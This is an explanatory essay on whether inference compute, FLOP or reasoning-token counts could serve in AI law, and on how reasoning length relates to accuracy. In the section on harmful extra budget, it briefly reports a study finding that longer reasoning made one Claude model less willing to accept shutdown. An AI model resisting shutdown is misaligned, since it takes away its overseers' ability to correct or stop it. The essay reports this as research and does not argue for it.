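# Should Inference Compute or Reasoning Length Appear in AI Regulation?

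## Reasoning models and the quantities a law could count

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained AI model, while training compute is the computation used to produce it. For years only training compute got much attention, because large language models, the programs behind chatbots, improved fairly predictably as developers spent more on training them, and answering a single question cost next to nothing. Reasoning models, which came later, write out their working before they answer. When OpenAI announced the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's scores on a difficult mathematics test. Scores rose with additional training in one chart and with the computation used on each question in the other. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, reads such results as a sign of a new period, in which part of what a model can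 do depends on how much someone pays to run it.

Reasoning length is measured in tokens. A tokenizer, which is software that developers choose before training, splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation and single characters. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) describes the usual way of building the vocabulary, which is to repeatedly merge the pairs of pieces that most often occur together in a large body of text until the vocabulary is full. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token in English. Even a capital letter or a space in front of a word such as "red" can turn it into a different token.

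A model generates its output one token at a time. It passes all the text so far through many layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. An ordinary model begins its answer with the first token it generates. A reasoning model first generates a chain of thought, in which it might restate the problem, try an approach, abandon it for another, and check a figure. The extra text helps because the model can do only a limited amount of arithmetic for each token. A problem that needs more steps has to be spread over several tokens, and the model can use everything it has already written when it computes the next one. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, they usually generate between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. OpenAI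 bills for these tokens but does not show their text.

A developer can use more compute on a question in two basic ways, separately or together. Sequential methods lengthen the chain of reasoning, so that later steps can build on or correct earlier ones. Parallel methods run the model several times on the same question and then choose an answer, for example by majority vote or with a checking program. Sequential methods take longer, while parallel attempts can all finish at once if there are enough chips. But no parallel attempt can build on another, and the quality of the result is limited by the method of choosing.

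Existing AI laws mostly count training compute. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, for instance, single out models by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) used to train them. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls current practice "a governance of training" and lists three regimes, in the EU, the US and the UK, none of which attaches a duty to inference. There is at least one partial exception. Ord points out that the Code of Practice under the EU Act requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute. Inference quantities could enter the law in four ways. A law could use an amount of inference compute to trigger duties. It could require safety tests to use a set inference budget, so that testers see what a model does when it runs at length. It could make companies disclose the amounts. And a court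 hearing a liability case could treat long reasoning by a model as evidence of care, or short reasoning as evidence of carelessness. All four uses need a quantity that everyone defines the same way.

### Five quantities

People use "reasoning length" and "inference compute" for at least five different things.

The most literal quantity a law could count is the number of reasoning tokens per answer, meaning the tokens a model generates on the way to one answer, excluding the user's prompt and the visible answer. It is also the easiest to get. Ansari found in the documentation of four large vendors (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) that all of them account for tokens by request and list reasoning tokens separately.

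FLOP per request is the amount of arithmetic the hardware performs to serve one request, including reading the prompt. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) calls this "inference compute" and distinguishes it from the cumulative compute needed to serve all users. Vendors record usage in tokens, so calculating FLOP from their records requires knowing the model's size.

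Elapsed time is how long the user waits between request and answer. It appeals to lawyers, who are used to asking how long a doctor or an auditor spent on a case.

The user or provider chooses a reasoning effort setting before the model starts. OpenAI's settings run from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", though its current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, rejects "none". Anthropic's *Effort* describes a similar setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At any given setting, the model uses more reasoning on hard problems and less on easy ones. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that no level guarantees any reasoning on every request, and that the amount per request tends to shrink as a conversation grows. The levels also aren't comparable between models. Anthropic warns that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of reasoning as on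 Sonnet 5, and it notes that Claude Fable 5 at its lower settings often outperforms earlier models at "xhigh", the second-highest. The default is "high" on most Claude models and "medium" on two of them. A rule requiring "high effort" would therefore require different things of different products, and a company could change what the rule required by recalibrating its settings.

The last quantity is a company's total inference compute, summed over all its users in a month or a year, which measures scale. Billions of trivial requests can produce an enormous total, and a handful of extraordinarily long reasoning runs would barely change it. A law would also have to define which inference counts. Ord distinguishes inference at deployment, which serves customers, from inference during training, where a developer runs a model at length to produce material for training the next one. On Ord's reading,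 the EU Act already counts the second kind as training compute, so including it in the inference total would count it twice.

Token totals have grown very fast. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) cites China's National Data Administration as reporting more than 140 trillion tokens a day in China by March 2026, up from about 100 billion in early 2024. A regulator can infer almost nothing from this 1,400-fold rise in roughly two years about whether any single answer took more computation than before.

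### From tokens to FLOP

The usual way to estimate FLOP from tokens is to assume that a model performs about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it generates. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and using one takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition to a running sum. The estimate counts only active parameters because many current models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks but run only a few for each token. The active parameters can therefore be a small fraction of the total.

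A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so writing 20,000 reasoning tokens for one answer takes 4 × 10^15 FLOP. About 2.5 billion such answers would equal 10^25 FLOP, the training compute threshold in the EU AI Act. A service with 250 million users would reach that total in a day if each user asked for ten such answers, but any single request would fall far below it.

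The shortcut leaves out two things. The first is attention, the step in which the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Its cost grows with the length of the text so far. Suppose, purely for illustration, that our model has 80 layers with an attention width of 8,192. By the formula that Aun and colleagues use, attention then costs about 1.3 million FLOP per token for every token already in the context. At the 20,000th token this adds 13% to the basic cost. At around 150,000 tokens it equals the basic cost, and the shortcut is off by half. (Their convention counts one of the two multiplications in attention; counting both would double these figures.)

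The second omission is the prompt, which the model must process before it writes anything. This takes another 2 FLOP per active parameter for each input token, again plus attention. The addition hardly matters when a short question leads to a long chain of reasoning. But if the same model is given a book-length prompt of 100,000 tokens, reading it takes 2 × 10^16 FLOP, five times as much as the 20,000 tokens of reasoning that follow. Providers often store the results of processing a prompt and reuse them when the same text comes back, which lowers the figure. A legal definition of FLOP per request would have to specify whether reused work counts.

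An example from Pistillo and Villalobos shows how much such details matter. They put the normal inference compute per request, for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, at around 10^11 FLOP, and treat anything above it as extra. By the shortcut, a model with 50 billion active parameters uses 10^11 FLOP to process a single token. Against that baseline, any answer of more than a few words is "above optimal", and one of 20,000 tokens uses 20,000 times the normal amount. The baseline makes sense per token, but they define it per request, which would classify nearly every request as using extra compute.

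A request's FLOP count also differs from the resources needed to serve it. A chip generating text spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, and it can fetch them once for many requests at once. Aun and colleagues calculate that, on one model and one graphics card, an output token takes 22.5 times as much processor time when a request runs alone as when it shares the card with 69 others, though the arithmetic for each request is the same. They also prove that no meter can have three properties at once: readings for single requests add up to the total, a request's reading does not depend on who else is using the machine, and readings exactly match the resources used. A FLOP count has the first two but lacks the third. That seems the right trade-off for a law, since legal duties should not depend on how busy a data centre is, but it means that a company's electricity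 or hardware bills will not convert neatly into FLOP.

### Hard cases

The table takes the answer from the worked example and changes one thing at a time. It uses the shortcut of 2 FLOP per active parameter and assumes each chain runs at 50 tokens per second, except in the row on faster serving.

| Case | Reasoning tokens | FLOP | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain, 100 billion active parameters | 20,000 | 4 × 10^15 | 400 seconds |
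| Same count, 10 billion active parameters | 20,000 | 4 × 10^14 | 400 seconds |
| Same text, tokenizer needing 35% more tokens | 27,000 | 5.4 × 10^15 | 540 seconds |
| Fifty chains of 400 tokens, run at once | 20,000 in all, 400 in each | 4 × 10^15 | 8 seconds |
| Serving ten times as fast | 20,000 | 4 × 10^15 | 40 seconds |
| 20,000 steps in internal vectors, no text | 0 | 4 × 10^15 | 400 seconds |

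The effort setting has no column because it could read "high" in every row.

Token counts cannot compare computation across models of different sizes, because two models that write equally long chains can differ tenfold or more in the computation they use. Tokens within a single chain also differ greatly in how much computation they need. In *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026), a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters reproduced 92 to 95% of the tokens in reference solutions that a Qwen model had generated for mathematics and programming problems. By the study's estimate, the most demanding tenth of tokens accounted for 64 to 80% of the compute that the text required. Most of a chain of thought therefore seems to be connecting prose that a tiny model could have supplied, with a few tokens that are much harder to produce. A token count weights all of these tokens equally, as does a FLOP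 count for an ordinary model.

The same text can also have different token counts depending on the tokenizer. Roberts and colleagues compared ten tokenizers and found that characters per token differed by some 20 to 50% in most kinds of text, and by 100% in strings of digits and in emojis. "Antidisestablishmentarianism" can be anywhere from four to nine tokens. The gaps are much wider across languages. Aun and colleagues ran 1,012 sentences in 18 languages through 16 tokenizers and found that Tamil needed 7.65 times as many tokens as English with Llama 3's tokenizer, and 1.47 times as many with Gemma 3's. Marathi needs about five times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's older tokenizer and three times as many with DeepSeek-V3's, according to *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026). How much this affects reasoning depends on the language of the model's chain of thought, which may differ from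 the user's.

A token count can change even if the law names a single company's products. When Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it changed the tokenizer, and the same input became 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. A threshold written in tokens would have covered up to about a quarter less text, without any amendment to the law. Counts also vary within a single model, though by less, because it can produce the same string with different tokens on different runs. In one example from *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025), this made identical output 7.7% more expensive. A law could tolerate that variation, but differences between tokenizers are a bigger problem, and they affect FLOP per request too. A wasteful tokenizer causes more computation, so the FLOP count measures computation correctly but is a misleading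 measure of how much the model worked through.

Elapsed time is the measure most visibly distorted when fifty short chains run in parallel replace one long one, since 400 seconds become eight. Whether the token count stays accurate depends on how the law is drafted. If it counts only the chain that led to the answer, a provider can use fifty times as much computation as the count suggests. Counting every attempt fixes this, but someone then has to record attempts that the user never sees. Billing systems already do some of this. An older OpenAI service has an option to generate several candidates and return only the best, and the customer pays for the tokens in all of them. The company's current "pro" mode likewise adds up all the model work behind an answer. Neither practice helps when the user does the sampling. A person can write a short script that sends the same question fifty times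 at low effort, then pick the best answer. The provider sees fifty small requests, and its records of FLOP per request and effort settings are accurate but don't show the total computation behind the chosen answer.

The problem is worse with agents, which are models that work in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, often for a long time. An agent can hand parts of a job to other agents, each of which generates its own chains of reasoning and returns a short result. The top agent may write a few thousand reasoning tokens while those below it write millions, and its effort setting is a poor guide to theirs. Anthropic recommends "low" for simple work such as that of subagents, and "xhigh" for jobs of over half an hour with token budgets in the millions, so a single job can run at several settings at once. Elapsed time also includes waiting for web pages to load and test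 programs to finish. If some of the agents run on another company's models, no one provider holds the full count. A regulator would want the compute per task, added up over every model involved, which none of the five quantities measures. Measuring it would require a way to link requests to the task they serve, across companies. Ansari rates provider signing of agents' tool calls and records as already in commercial use, but adds that proof an outsider could check is still missing.

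Elapsed time is the weakest of the five quantities as a measure of reasoning. It is the only one that faster chips change, and it can vary even without new hardware. OpenAI sells the same model, GPT-6 Astra, with a Fast mode and an Ultrafast mode. Answers can also take longer when servers are busy, because a chip that serves more requests together takes longer over each step. If a court took a four-minute answer as more careful than a one-minute answer, the difference might only reflect which plan the user paid for or how busy the servers were that day.

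So far FLOP have held up best. Filler tokens test a different assumption, that a long chain contains thinking somebody could read. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a model can benefit from tokens with no content. The researchers trained small models on two artificial problems, one of which asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero, and put a row of dots between question and answer. With the dots, the models solved cases that they failed when they had to answer at once. The model runs all its layers at each dot, as it would at any other token, and can use the results when it answers. The effect was hard to produce without specially designed training, and the experiment is by now an old one on toy models. But it shows that a token count can be a rough gauge of computation without being evidence of deliberation. A chain of 20,000 dots takes about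 as much computation as one of 20,000 words, but it gives no sign that the model weighed alternatives or considered risks.

A model can also reason at length without producing an answer. The software developer Simon Willison asked Claude Fable 5.2 to draw a pelican on a bicycle at each of its five effort levels. The second-highest level produced the best picture. At the highest, "max", the model ran out of tokens after using 128,000 and returned no image, even though this request ranked first of the five in tokens, FLOP, time and effort setting. OpenAI warns its customers that a model may use up its token allowance on reasoning before it produces any visible output, and suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens to start.

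The last case, reasoning without text, is the worst for token counts. Before choosing each token, a model produces a vector, a long list of numbers, from which it works out the probabilities for that token. Choosing one token discards most of the information in the vector. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao and colleagues instead fed the vector straight back in as the next input for several rounds, and the model produced text only for the answer. With a small GPT-2-type model, this method did better than written reasoning on logic puzzles that required searching among many paths, and took far fewer steps, but it did worse on school mathematics. As far as their documentation shows, the large commercial services still reason in text, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both count and bill reasoning in tokens. If a provider switched to reasoning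 without text, its count of reasoning tokens would fall to zero with no drop in computation.

FLOP per request could still be counted after the switch, though the shortcut for estimating it might not work. Each round through the vector still takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so the total can be estimated if someone reports the number of rounds. A model could also run the same layers several times before it emits each token, which would make its compute per token a multiple of what its parameter count implies. In both designs, a regulator could no longer work out the amount of computation from the tokens and would have to get it from the company's own records of what its machines did.

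## Does longer reasoning make answers more accurate?

People tend to conflate three claims about reasoning length. A larger reasoning budget usually makes a model more likely to get a given question right, up to a point and with some odd exceptions. But a model's long answers tend to be wrong more often than its short ones. Models that write more aren't necessarily better than models that write less either, since some of the best models of 2026 write less than average.

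Extra reasoning can improve accuracy even when long answers are less accurate than short ones. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, once with a small reasoning budget and once with a large one.

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy questions | 500 tokens each, 90 right | 1,000 tokens each, 95 right |
| 100 hard questions | 5,000 tokens each, 30 right | 10,000 tokens each, 50 right |

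The larger budget helps on both kinds of question and raises the total from 120 right answers to 145. Yet long reasoning would look harmful to an inspector who saw only the log of the large-budget run, because the 1,000-token answers are right 95% of the time and the 10,000-token answers only 50% of the time. Difficulty is a confounder, a hidden common cause of both the long reasoning and the mistakes. If the inspector made the company go back to the small budget, the number of hard questions answered correctly would drop from 50 to 30.

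Models write more on hard questions. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sorted math competition problems into thirds by how often each model solved them. A Llama-based model with 49 billion parameters averaged 5,700 reasoning tokens on the easiest third and 16,600 on the hardest. A 2025 version of DeepSeek R1, a large open Chinese model, averaged 13,000 and 28,400. Because harder questions get both longer reasoning and more wrong answers, pooling different questions can't show how length affects accuracy. A study has to compare answers to the same question, and it has to vary the reasoning budget if it wants to measure the budget's effect.

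### What a larger budget buys

The o1 charts from 2024 showed accuracy rising with the computation spent on each question. That same year, Snell and colleagues studied how best to divide an inference budget between repeated attempts and self-correction. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes this work and reports another group's finding that performance grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so going from 10 attempts to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that a small model can sometimes beat a much larger one if the budget is spent well. In the early open experiment *s1* (2025), however, the gains from longer thinking eventually flattened out, or the reasoning reached the limit on how much text the model could handle.

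Curves for 2026 models look similar. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, ran Claude Fable 5.1 (the predecessor of Fable 5.2) at all five effort levels on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The model scored 58 at "low", where it generated 13.1 million tokens over the whole index, and 66 at "max", where it generated 143.7 million, about eleven times as many. Going from "xhigh" to "max" raised the score by one point and the cost per task by 38%.

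Going from no reasoning to some reasoning can matter much more than reasoning for longer. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested whether models can work out what context-dependent words such as "here" or "this" refer to. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, which gives each type of case equal weight, rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at its highest setting. The gain is smaller on broader tests. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra scores 45 without reasoning, using 12 million tokens (*GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)*), and 57 at "max", using 54.3 million (*GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*). That is a gain of 12 points, but the index seems to have changed, because Astra tied with Fable 5.1 at 66 in September. If the 45 dates from before the change, it should be compared with the 66, which makes the gain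 21 points.

Raising effort to the top setting often doesn't improve accuracy. *FutureSim* (2026) tested GPT-5.5's forecasts of world events at five effort levels. Accuracy improved up to "high", where the model also made many more tool calls, but "xhigh" brought no further gain. In the test of context-dependent words, two Gemini 3 models did slightly worse at "high" than at a lower setting, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse at "max" than at "high".

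When software can check each attempt, the gains from more inference compute continue for much longer. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system in which models write programs along with machine-checked proofs that the programs work, and reports no plateau over several orders of magnitude of inference compute. A wrong attempt does little harm because the checker rejects it and the model can try again.

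How a system uses its compute budget also matters. WybeCoder's developers examined when starting a second copy of the system becomes a better use of compute than letting the first continue. With agents that split a proof into parts and shared their progress, this happened only after 1,200 model calls. With a single agent working in sequence, it happened after 22. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating such different procedures as interchangeable under a single "budget" number. A law that set a budget in calls or tokens would treat them that way.

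*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) plots benchmark scores against inference tokens for models released in successive half-years. Newer models score higher for the same number of tokens and can usually benefit from using more. Returns still diminished in every period, and in most periods the run with the most tokens did not get the highest score. The plots pool different models, so part of the flattening may come from which models use the most tokens. A cleaner comparison uses two open OpenAI models released on the same day, each at three effort levels. On a scientific coding test, the larger model gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one, but on a test of tool use the smaller model gained more.

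Raising a model's effort level makes up for carelessness better than for lack of ability. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* advises programmers to raise the effort level if Claude skipped a file or didn't run the tests, and to switch to a more capable model if Claude had all the information, clearly tried and still got it wrong.

### When extra budget does harm

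In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy. They built most of these tasks themselves, because accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high however long the models reasoned. They tested nine models in two ways. In the controlled version, they requested a certain amount of reasoning by naming a token budget or choosing an effort setting. In the natural version, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers per question and ranked them from shortest to longest. Only the controlled version tests the effect of requesting a budget, and even there the request had only a modest effect on how long the models reasoned.

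In the simplest task, the model reads a statement such as "you have an apple and an orange," followed by one to five irrelevant pieces of arithmetic or computer code, and then has to say how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90% when the distraction was arithmetic and to about 80% when it was code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed steady on the arithmetic version and improved with more reasoning on the code version. DeepSeek R1's accuracy did not drop much in the controlled arithmetic test, but in the natural one, its longest answers to questions with five distractors were right 30% of the time, compared with 70% for its shortest.

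One variant used trivial questions worded to look like famous puzzles. One question mentions the birthday paradox, about how likely it is that two people in a room share a birthday, and then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the paradox and tried to solve it. Adding more distractors raised accuracy, most of all for o3, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study are the best predictor, correlating with the real grades at 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict little. Giving it 8 or 16 examples of students with their grades largely removed the problem.

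Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of safety questions. On questions about being switched off, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% with longer reasoning. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and barely changed for R1. The longer answers also tended to question whether the model's stated preference was real. The researchers focused on this set because it showed the clearest trend. Most of the other sets were flat or noisy, so this one isn't typical.

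These tasks are mostly artificial, as Gema and colleagues acknowledge, and the models date from 2025. Still, the results establish that a larger reasoning budget can lower accuracy on easy questions surrounded by irrelevant but tempting material. Real prompts often contain such material, for example when a search tool returns documents only loosely related to the question.

Newer models can still do worse on some tasks at higher effort. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on conflicts between agents that operate computers, with a limit of 20 steps per task. Between low and high effort, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7.0 percentage points and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 3.7. Claude Opus 5 gained 1.7, which could be chance. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 10.5 points. At high effort, it failed 63 tasks that it had passed at low effort and passed none that it had failed. That looks more like a breakdown than gradually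 worse judgement. Even models whose overall score didn't change had about 34 tasks flip in each direction. Running out of steps is one possible cause of failures at higher effort, since models used more steps there, and the share of tasks on which Claude Opus 4.8 hit the limit rose from 0.8% to 6.2%.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known criticism of long reasoning is *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made gradually harder. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Eight disks take at least 255 moves, and ten take at least 1,023. The researchers compared versions of the same model with and without reasoning, allowing up to 64,000 tokens and making 25 attempts at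 each puzzle size.

On small puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both versions fell to zero, and supplying the solution method in the prompt did not help. Reasoning grew longer as the puzzles got larger, then began to shrink just before accuracy collapsed, even though the models were mostly far below their token limit.

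*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, raises three objections. Some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, had no solution because they involved six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. In the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes stopped on purpose, writing that they were keeping the answer short. And when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

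The objection about impossible puzzles is plainly right, but the objection about output length is weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, yet most models' accuracy collapsed before nine. Lawsen responds that models misjudge how much room they have for output.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, it solved cases with up to 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It used the most tokens and failed most often on small puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three.

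So the River Crossing result doesn't stand, but the Tower of Hanoi result holds for models of that period. It seems to reflect difficulty in carrying out a long procedure without a mistake. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), researchers gave models an explicit method for a ten-disk tower and relabelled the disks at random to rule out memorised solutions. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of requested moves grew. The limit also depends on the set-up. A system of language models described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) completed the twenty-disk version, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake.

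For a regulator, the most useful finding in this dispute is probably that reasoning can get shorter once questions pass some level of difficulty. In the invented table, harder questions always produced longer reasoning. Short reasoning may mean that the question was easy, or that it was hard and the model cut its reasoning short.

### Long and short answers to the same question

A model's answers to the same question can differ greatly in length because it picks each token partly at random. Hassid and colleagues used this variation to compare long and short reasoning without confounding by question difficulty. They had four open models answer each question 20 times, then compared the shortest answer, the longest and one chosen at random. The table gives the average results for 90 problems from three mathematics competitions, with the mean number of reasoning tokens in brackets.

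| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Super, 49 billion parameters | 63.4% (7,083) | 47.7% (12,270) | 28.9% (19,098) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 60.0% (5,791) | 55.5% (11,218) | 37.8% (19,233) |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 71.1% (10,109) | 68.9% (14,685) | 56.7% (21,867) |
| DeepSeek R1, 670 billion | 83.3% (12,750) | 78.2% (18,954) | 58.9% (24,615) |

The longest answers did much worse in every case. The shortest answer's advantage over a random one is less certain, since QwQ's 2.2 points amount to two problems out of 90. The researchers also left out answers that hit the 32,768-token limit, many of which were stuck in endless loops. Including them would have made the longest answers look even worse. Similarly, *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that wrong answers were significantly longer than right ones.

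Hassid and colleagues' data contain an exception. On the hardest third of a set of graduate-level science questions, right answers were as long as wrong ones or slightly longer for all four models. A quick answer may be a guess when a question is near the limit of what a model can do.

Even when the question is held fixed, the extra length may not have caused the mistakes. A model that starts badly will go back and try again, which makes its chain longer. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "however" as signs of backtracking, and the 32-billion-parameter version of R1 averaged 95 of them in right answers and 352 in wrong ones. That could happen whether the length caused the mistakes or early mistakes caused the length. The researchers also trained a model on short chains, and it averaged 57.9% on the mathematics problems, compared with 56.0% after training on long ones.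 This difference is in the same direction as the gap in the table but far smaller, which suggests that much of the gap comes from chains that were long because they were going wrong.

On the logic puzzles that Gema and colleagues used, accuracy could rise with the reasoning budget but fall with the length of the answer. Claude Opus 4 improved overall when they raised the budget, though with a dip in the middle. When they kept the budget fixed and compared its five answers to each puzzle, the longer ones were right less often. OpenAI's o3-mini showed the same reversal. On these puzzles, a company would have been right to raise the budget even though an inspector would have had good reason to distrust the longest answers.

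Stopping a chain of reasoning at various points and asking for an answer tests more directly whether the last part does harm. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tested six models this way. Between 41 and 74% of the reasoning came after accuracy had peaked, and by the end accuracy had dropped by 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points. These figures exaggerate the gain possible in practice, because the paper located the peak in hindsight and any peak is partly luck. Most late steps made no difference to accuracy. The models that wasted the most tokens did not necessarily lose the most accuracy.

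A system can also use a lot of computation and still produce short chains. Hassid and colleagues propose running a model several times at once, stopping every run as soon as three have finished, and taking a majority vote among those three. This beat a vote among all the runs at every level of compute they tried. As they started more runs, computation and accuracy went up, but the number of tokens in the winning chains went down.

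### Why reasoning helps and why it goes wrong

Extra tokens add computation and give a model the chance to notice a mistake or try a different approach. Some questions also seem to need a minimum number of tokens. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested many ways of getting models to shorten their reasoning. It found that each question had a sharp token threshold below which models failed, more or less regardless of how they had shortened their reasoning.

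On the other side, every step is another chance to go wrong. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, built a simple mathematical model of this. Suppose that a model divides a problem into N steps. At each step it picks the wrong thing to work out next with probability σ, and otherwise gets the result wrong with probability E. If it can't repair mistakes, its accuracy is proportional to

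[(1 − σ) × (1 − E)]^N

Dividing the problem into more steps makes each one easier, so E falls. But σ doesn't fall, because it depends on the difficulty of the whole problem. Once the steps are easy, adding more only adds chances to choose wrongly. If σ is 1% and E is zero, a 24-step solution succeeds 79% of the time and a 100-step solution 37%. So accuracy rises with length up to a best length and then falls.

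Wu and colleagues found this pattern in small models they trained to add numbers. On problems with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with five steps, 89% with twelve and 68% with one step per addition. They also had Qwen models of different sizes solve 30 hard competition problems, 60 times each, at varying lengths. The best length was 14 steps for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and only 4 for one with 72 billion. For the smallest model, the best length increased with problem difficulty. A legal minimum length that suited the small model would make the large one less accurate, by up to 40 percentage points if the minimum forced it to use its longest solutions.

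The weak point of this theory is its assumption that mistakes are permanent. Lawsen objects to a similar calculation, in which a model that gets 99.99% of tokens right would complete 10,000 tokens without error only 37% of the time. Reasoning models go back and correct themselves, and if errors just accumulated, chains of 20,000 tokens would almost never end in a right answer. Wu and colleagues mostly studied models that don't reason at length like this. Accumulated errors probably explain failures on the Tower of Hanoi, where one illegal move ruins the solution, better than they explain failures in ordinary mathematics. The source of the errors is also disputed, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes them to the limited capacity of attention rather than the difficulty of each step.

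Longer reasoning also gives models more opportunity to be distracted by irrelevant details. In the counting task, Gema and colleagues saw models consider the simple answer partway through and then return to those details. The models tended to use everything in the prompt, which often helps but in this case drew them away from the simple answer.

Models also repeat themselves. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reproduces a chain in which a model kept writing the same guess about a Tower of Hanoi problem, starting each time with "Wait" as if reconsidering but adding nothing new. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that some reasoning models write tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems, with hardly any gain in accuracy.

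Longer reasoning can also make a model's answers less consistent, even as its most common answer becomes more accurate. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compared models trained to reason at different lengths and found that the accuracy of single answers peaked at a medium length. When each question was asked many times and the most common answer was taken, accuracy kept improving with length. With longer reasoning, the right answer was still more common than any other, but more of the responses were scattered among different wrong answers. A user who asks once would therefore do best with medium-length reasoning, while one who can ask many times and take the most common answer would do better with longer reasoning.

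### Comparing models with each other

Token use is a poor way to tell a good model from a bad one. GPT-6 Astra at "max" scores 57 on the Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 37 for comparable models, and writes about a quarter fewer tokens than their median. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that it ties for first place among coding agents and uses the fewest tokens of any of them. Yet Fable 5.1 beats its predecessor, Fable 5, by four points while writing about 1.7 times as many tokens. In the test of context-dependent words, Gemini 3 Pro at "low" (0.965) scored higher than GPT-5.2 at its highest setting (0.942).

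This is what one would expect if ability comes mostly from something other than reasoning length. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training compute score higher at any given number of inference tokens. A weak model can make up some of the difference by reasoning longer, so a long chain of reasoning might come from a strong model on a hard problem or a weak model on a moderately hard one.

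### What the length of one answer reveals

A regulator can roughly estimate the computation behind an answer from the model's size and the number of reasoning tokens it used, but the token count is little help in judging whether the answer is right. In Hassid and colleagues' data, DeepSeek R1's wrong answers to medium-difficulty mathematics problems averaged 20,900 tokens and its right answers to the hardest ones averaged 23,000. An answer that took 21,000 tokens could easily belong to either group.

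A token count is more useful with a baseline. If the same model at the same setting usually needs 10,000 tokens for similar questions, then 21,000 is a mild warning sign and a reason to have someone check the answer. It isn't evidence of wrongdoing, and it may not be a warning sign at all if the question was near the limit of what the model can do. An unusually low count is even harder to interpret, because a strong model may have solved the problem quickly, or a model may have stopped working on one that was too hard.

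The regulator also cannot tell from one answer whether more reasoning would have helped. In the 2026 experiment that stopped chains of reasoning partway, the amount of useless reasoning varied widely even between runs of the same model on the same question, so there is no correct length to compare a single answer with. To find out whether a larger budget would have helped, someone has to run the question many more times, at several budgets, and compare how often the answers are right.

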